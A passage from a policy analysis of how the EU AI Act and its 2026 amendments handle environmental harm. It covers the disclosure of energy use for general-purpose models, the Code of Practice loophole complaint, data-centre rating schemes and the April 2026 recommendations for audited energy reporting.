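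The duty to report incidents is binding. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, defines a serious incident to include any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to the environment. If an AI safety component at a waterworks released too much chlorine and killed the fish downstream, the provider would have to report it. But the provider of a system that works as intended has nothing to report, however much carbon the system emits. Warso and Shrishak's summary, that providers "must account for direct or indirect harm to the environment", makes the duty sound wider than it is.

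Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct on the environmental footprint of ordinary systems, as the 2021 draft did. The codes can cover an AI system's impact on environmental sustainability and elements of the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI. They should have clear objectives and indicators, which the guidelines' own checklist lacked. According to CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure*, the Commission must assess the codes' effect within two years of the law's application and every three years after that.

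Two exceptions make it easier to use AI for environmental purposes. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include environmental protection. If a flood damaged a chemical works, an authority could allow a new river-monitoring system onto the market while the assessment continued. Warso and Shrishak write that such systems need not fulfil the law's obligations. This overstates the exception, because the authority must still conclude that the system meets the main technical requirements. Article 59 applies to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under official supervision. It lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest such as biodiversity or climate protection. Neither exception requires the developer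 to show that the benefit outweighs the system's own environmental footprint.

### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. Parliament adopted the resulting text in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the text entered into force on 27 July. The omnibus did not change the environmental aim, the definition of a serious incident, either exception or the environmental codes. It added a new Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias and is separate from the dropped Parliament principle that had the same number.

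The omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The article on incident reporting wasn't postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so providers will probably have little to report before the end of 2027. The omnibus also sends some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Reports from the waterworks would still go to the national authority.

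### A missed opportunity?

*The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, a commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, calls the law a missed opportunity. It points to the burden on people outside Europe, such as the residents of Cerrillos in Chile. They had to go to court for information about a planned Google data centre that would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The commentary also casts doubt on whether voluntary codes will help, given the poor record of the EU's earlier code on disinformation.

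Warso and Shrishak object that the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is optimistic about what van Wynsberghe calls AI for sustainability but shows little commitment to the sustainability of AI. The opening recitals support their reading. Recital 4 describes how AI can benefit biodiversity, energy efficiency and the climate. Recital 5 lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, but not environmental harm. Warso and Shrishak think this optimism distracts from whether the environmental and social harms of AI are acceptable at all.

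There is a good case for leaving most of this to other laws. The AI Act is essentially a product safety law, and the omnibus describes its high-risk rules as a response to problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Electricity use is not specific to AI, since a data centre that streams films also needs power and cooling, and a rule for AI alone would lead to disputes over which servers count. The EU already caps the emissions of its power stations through emissions trading and makes larger data centres report their energy and water use. Even the Böll Foundation's commentary recommends looking at the digital industry as a whole, partly because it is hard to trace the consumption of each application.

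This defence is strong for emissions within the EU, where a carbon cap will do more to cut emissions than logging requirements for a recruitment tool. It is weaker for models trained elsewhere. European rules on power stations and data centres don't apply to a data centre in Texas or Cerrillos, whereas the AI Act applies to any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. Energy law also covers how much power a building uses, without assessing whether a particular model was worth training.

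## Measuring and disclosing the energy use of AI models

One environmental duty in the AI Act applies to individual models, wherever their developers trained them. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to document how much energy it consumes. This is the closest the law comes to the compulsory carbon reports that van Wynsberghe called for in 2021, but companies don't have to report the figure unless an authority asks for it.

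### What providers must document

Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation for the model and keep it up to date. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computing resources used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. For example, a company that rented 1,000 processors for 50 days has used 1.2 million processor-hours. If each processor draws 700 watts, and cooling and other overheads add 20%, the total is about 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh).

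Annex XI does not specify whether the energy figure should cover training alone or inference as well. In practice, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that helps providers comply with the Act, has limited it to training. Providers who fill in the Code's Model Documentation Form give the energy used in training and describe how they measured or estimated it. For inference, they give only the amount of computation the model needs for a benchmark task, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

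Gupta, Hacker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy* that this count is a poor guide to electricity use. An old chip uses more electricity per operation than a new one, and a processor waiting for data uses electricity without calculating anything. They also criticise the form for leaving the choice of method to the company. One provider might include failed training runs and data-centre cooling while another leaves both out, so an official comparing the two figures would learn little about the models.

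The AI Office and national authorities can see a model's energy figures on request, but researchers and the public cannot. Companies that build products on the model receive other technical documentation, but not these figures. For example, a company that builds a housing-benefit chatbot for a council has no right to know how much energy went into training the underlying model. No independent auditor has checked the figures that authorities receive.

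### Why inference matters

A hypothetical model uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), of electricity in training. If it then answers 100 million requests a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, it uses 30 MWh a day, and after about 333 days, answering requests has used as much electricity as training did. After two years, answering requests has used about 22 GWh, but the provider's form still lists only the 10 GWh used in training.

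Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, reach that point much sooner. Gupta and colleagues cite the AI Energy Score, a project supported by the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, which found that reasoning models use 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much. At 30 times the energy per request, the hypothetical model would use 900 MWh a day and match the energy used to train it in about 11 days. Even if only one request in ten used reasoning, this would take less than three months.

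The figure of 0.3 watt-hours per request is an assumption. Companies have published some figures, but Gupta and colleagues consider them too poorly documented to be reliable. The result also depends heavily on how much the model is used. If a factory's fault-detection model took 1 MWh to train and answers 1,000 requests a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, it would take about nine years to use as much electricity as its training did. A form that covers only training energy therefore includes most of the electricity used by a rarely used model but very little of that used by a popular chatbot.

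Governments planning power stations and grids have the same problem on a larger scale. Forecasts of how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2030 range from 210 to nearly 8,000 terawatt-hours, according to research that Gupta and colleagues cite.

### The search for a method

At a Commission event in November 2024, Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said that AI's energy consumption had come up in the negotiations on the Act but was "hardly possible to measure" (Kroet, in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*). This is too pessimistic for training, since Google's researchers had called the calculation straightforward in 2021. Her claim is stronger for inference, because the energy per request varies with the length of the answer, the chip, and how many requests the provider processes together.

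The law offers two ways to establish a common method. Under Article 53, the Commission can adopt a delegated act setting out how providers measure and calculate energy use. Kilian Gross of the AI Office told the same event that his office could do so once it had a methodology. Under Article 40, the Commission also asks standards bodies to write technical standards. One request covers the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume over their lifecycle, and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the standards bodies had not delivered the standards by the summer of 2026, so the detailed requirements remained undefined. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards in general more transparent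 (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Meanwhile, the Commission had ordered a study on measuring and promoting energy-efficient AI. Its consultation for the study opened in April 2026 and ran until 15 May, MLex reported in *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation was aimed at AI developers, deployers and their suppliers, and it covered both training and inference. Its questions included whether companies can obtain the necessary data and which performance measures are suitable, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

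A model that uses half as much energy per answer as another is no more efficient if half its answers are wrong and people have to ask again. A fair comparison would use the energy per correctly completed task, but companies would then argue about which tasks to include.

The Commission also wants the study to help it design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. But the AI Act gives it no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. Article 53 is about documentation for the authorities, so a power to standardise the figures does not obviously allow the Commission to make companies show them to customers. A voluntary label would avoid this problem, but the providers of the least efficient models would have good reason not to use it.

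### The complaint about the Code of Practice

The Code's form also lets a provider leave out the training energy if it cannot make an estimate because its supplier of hardware or computing power has withheld critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole in July 2025 and urged the Commission to close it when assessing the Code (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

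The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudswoman that the exemption violated the text of the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

Lagodinsky has the better reading of the law. Annex XI already provides for an estimate when a company doesn't know its energy consumption. A firm that rents its processors may not know their exact power draw, but it has an invoice for the hours, and the rough calculation above needs little more. The Code cannot change the Act, so a company that leaves the figure out might still be in breach. But providers use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and an authority would find it awkward to pursue a provider that had filled in the form as instructed.

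Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to address the complaint about energy and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code by an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Lagodinsky had suggested such an act so that the rules would apply uniformly. However, if the Code were approved without being amended first, the exemption would also have general validity throughout the EU.

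On 8 October 2026 Anjinho closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudswoman cannot give the Commission orders, so her decision did not by itself remove the exemption.

### Ratings for data centres

The EU has moved faster on the data centres where models run. On 21 September 2026 the Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a law firm's commentary on the July draft, explains that the scheme supplements the Energy Efficiency Directive, not the AI Act. From the summer of 2027 the scheme will grade data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use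 and clean power. Minimum performance rules are to follow separately in 2027, according to Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026). Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated regulation before it takes effect. Neither an objection nor confirmation that the scheme passed their scrutiny has come to light.

A data centre's energy class is a poor guide to the energy use of any particular model. The draft annexes of March 2026 based the class on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A (European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026)). Under that draft, a data centre whose computers use 100 GWh a year could get an A with a total of 115 GWh. If it then doubled its computing and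 cut its PUE to 1.10, it would use 220 GWh and keep its A. PUE measures only the overhead, so the class would not depend on what the computers were used for.

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, raised a similar objection in a September complaint under the Aarhus Convention on access to environmental information. It argues that nothing technical prevents the EU from publishing actual consumption, and that the choice of ratios favours the industry. A 2024 law that technology companies had lobbied for bars the Commission and national governments from publishing figures for individual sites. The Commission therefore publishes only totals, such as the 20.7 terawatt-hours that Europe's data centres used in 2025, about as much as Croatia (Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). The convention's compliance committee was due to rule in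 November on whether the complaint was admissible.

### The April 2026 recommendations

In April 2026 van Wynsberghe returned to these questions in a report for Germany's environment ministry, written with Udit Gupta, Lynn Kaack and Emma Strubell, who work on computing, AI and climate policy, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker. Strubell had led the 2019 study from which van Wynsberghe took her five-car figure. The report sets out who should disclose what much more precisely than van Wynsberghe's 2021 paper, and it does not repeat her proposal to forbid training for particular tasks.

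It mainly calls for standardised, independently audited and public figures on the energy that general-purpose models use, including for inference. It also calls for regulators to define standard tasks, so that people can compare models, and to track total emissions and water consumption as well as efficiency. The Commission could probably do part of this alone, since the Act lets it prescribe methods and update Annex XI by delegated act. It would be harder to require publication and audits that way, because the Act treats the documentation as confidential information for the authorities.

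The authors suggest building the audits on the checks in the Code of Practice for model safety and on Germany's Energy Efficiency Act. They call the Code's audits "mandatory", which is too strong because companies can decline to sign the Code.

They also want data centre operators to report training and inference separately, which would let regulators check the totals that model companies supply. But they would exempt operators who cannot see what their customers' computers are doing, such as those who rent out space and power. They say most German data centres work this way, so the exemption could cover most of the country's sector.

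### Reports from the users of AI

The second proposal covers the environmental effects of how people use AI. An AI system may help a power company waste less electricity or help an oil company find more oil, and hardly anyone tracks either effect. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to follow the instructions and supervise the system, but it sets no environmental duty. Gupta and colleagues want it to also require deployers to describe, at least in words, how their system affects emissions and water.

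This is a sensible addition, but it is in the wrong place. The council would have to describe the environmental effects of its software for ranking job applicants, while an oil company that uses AI to look for new fields would generally not have to describe anything. Parliament's amendments had the same weakness. The paper also proposes a central database in which organisations with public-facing models would report what people use them for. This would cover chatbots but probably not an oil company's internal system.

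### A right to a green model

The third proposal would give users several rights they don't have under current EU law. Platforms would have to let them choose, as their default, the most energy-efficient model that can handle the required kind of input and output, such as text or images. Advanced reasoning would be off until the user switched it on, and an indicator would show the extra energy it uses. Users could also turn off generative AI altogether, for example to get search results without an AI summary. The proposal is based on the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, although the paper admits that platforms have made that option cumbersome and that it doesn't stay switched on.

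In the hypothetical model above, turning reasoning off for the one request in ten that uses it would cut consumption from 117 to 30 MWh a day, provided the answer without reasoning is good enough. For a simple question it usually will be, and a user would have to ask 30 times before the energy advantage disappeared. But without reasoning, the model might never solve a hard programming problem. Users may also misjudge which questions are hard. The paper concedes that software that sends each request to a suitable model could save more energy than users' own choices, and that the "reasoning off" default should be dropped if studies show that such software saves much more.

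A switch for each prompt also suits chatbots better than AI agents, which send many requests to a model during one long task. The authors expect agents to increase energy use considerably, but they do not specify how an agent under their green default should divide its work between models that use less energy and models that use more.

### Secrecy and cost

AI companies have a commercial reason to object to publishing energy figures, which indirectly reveal how large a model is. A competitor who knows the energy used per request can also guess what the company pays to answer it, and therefore how far it could cut its prices. The authors say in their summary that the need for the data outweighs this disadvantage, but in the body of the report they say only that it is "not clear" that the disadvantage outweighs the need.

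The cautious version is easier to defend, and their proposal for data centres contains a reasonable compromise. They would accept published totals, with the details available to independent auditors where confidentiality is a concern. A model company could likewise publish its energy use for a set of standard tasks and show an auditor how it arrived at the figures.

The other objection is cost. Laura Jugel, a legal officer at the AI Office, said at the 2024 event that the high cost of documentation burdened companies and was one reason to seek a common method. The authors reply that data centre operators already track much of the information internally, including water use, cooling needs and hardware replacement. They also argue that companies building on general-purpose models would save money if they could see which model uses less energy. Both points are plausible for large providers and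 their customers, but a small firm that trains its own model on rented processors would still have to pay the auditor.

Elsewhere the authors recommend carbon pricing for data centres, partly because it would make many reporting duties "obsolete". This seems inconsistent with the long list of reporting duties in the same document. A carbon price gives operators a reason to save energy without having to report it, but the council can't use it to find out which of two chatbots uses less electricity.

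The environment ministry has the report on its website, but this does not commit it to the recommendations. Germany could not carry out most of the recommendations about models by itself, because only the EU can change the AI Act. Public procurement is an exception. The authors want government agencies to favour AI suppliers that meet energy standards and publish their emissions, and a German council could put such a condition in the tender for its next chatbot.
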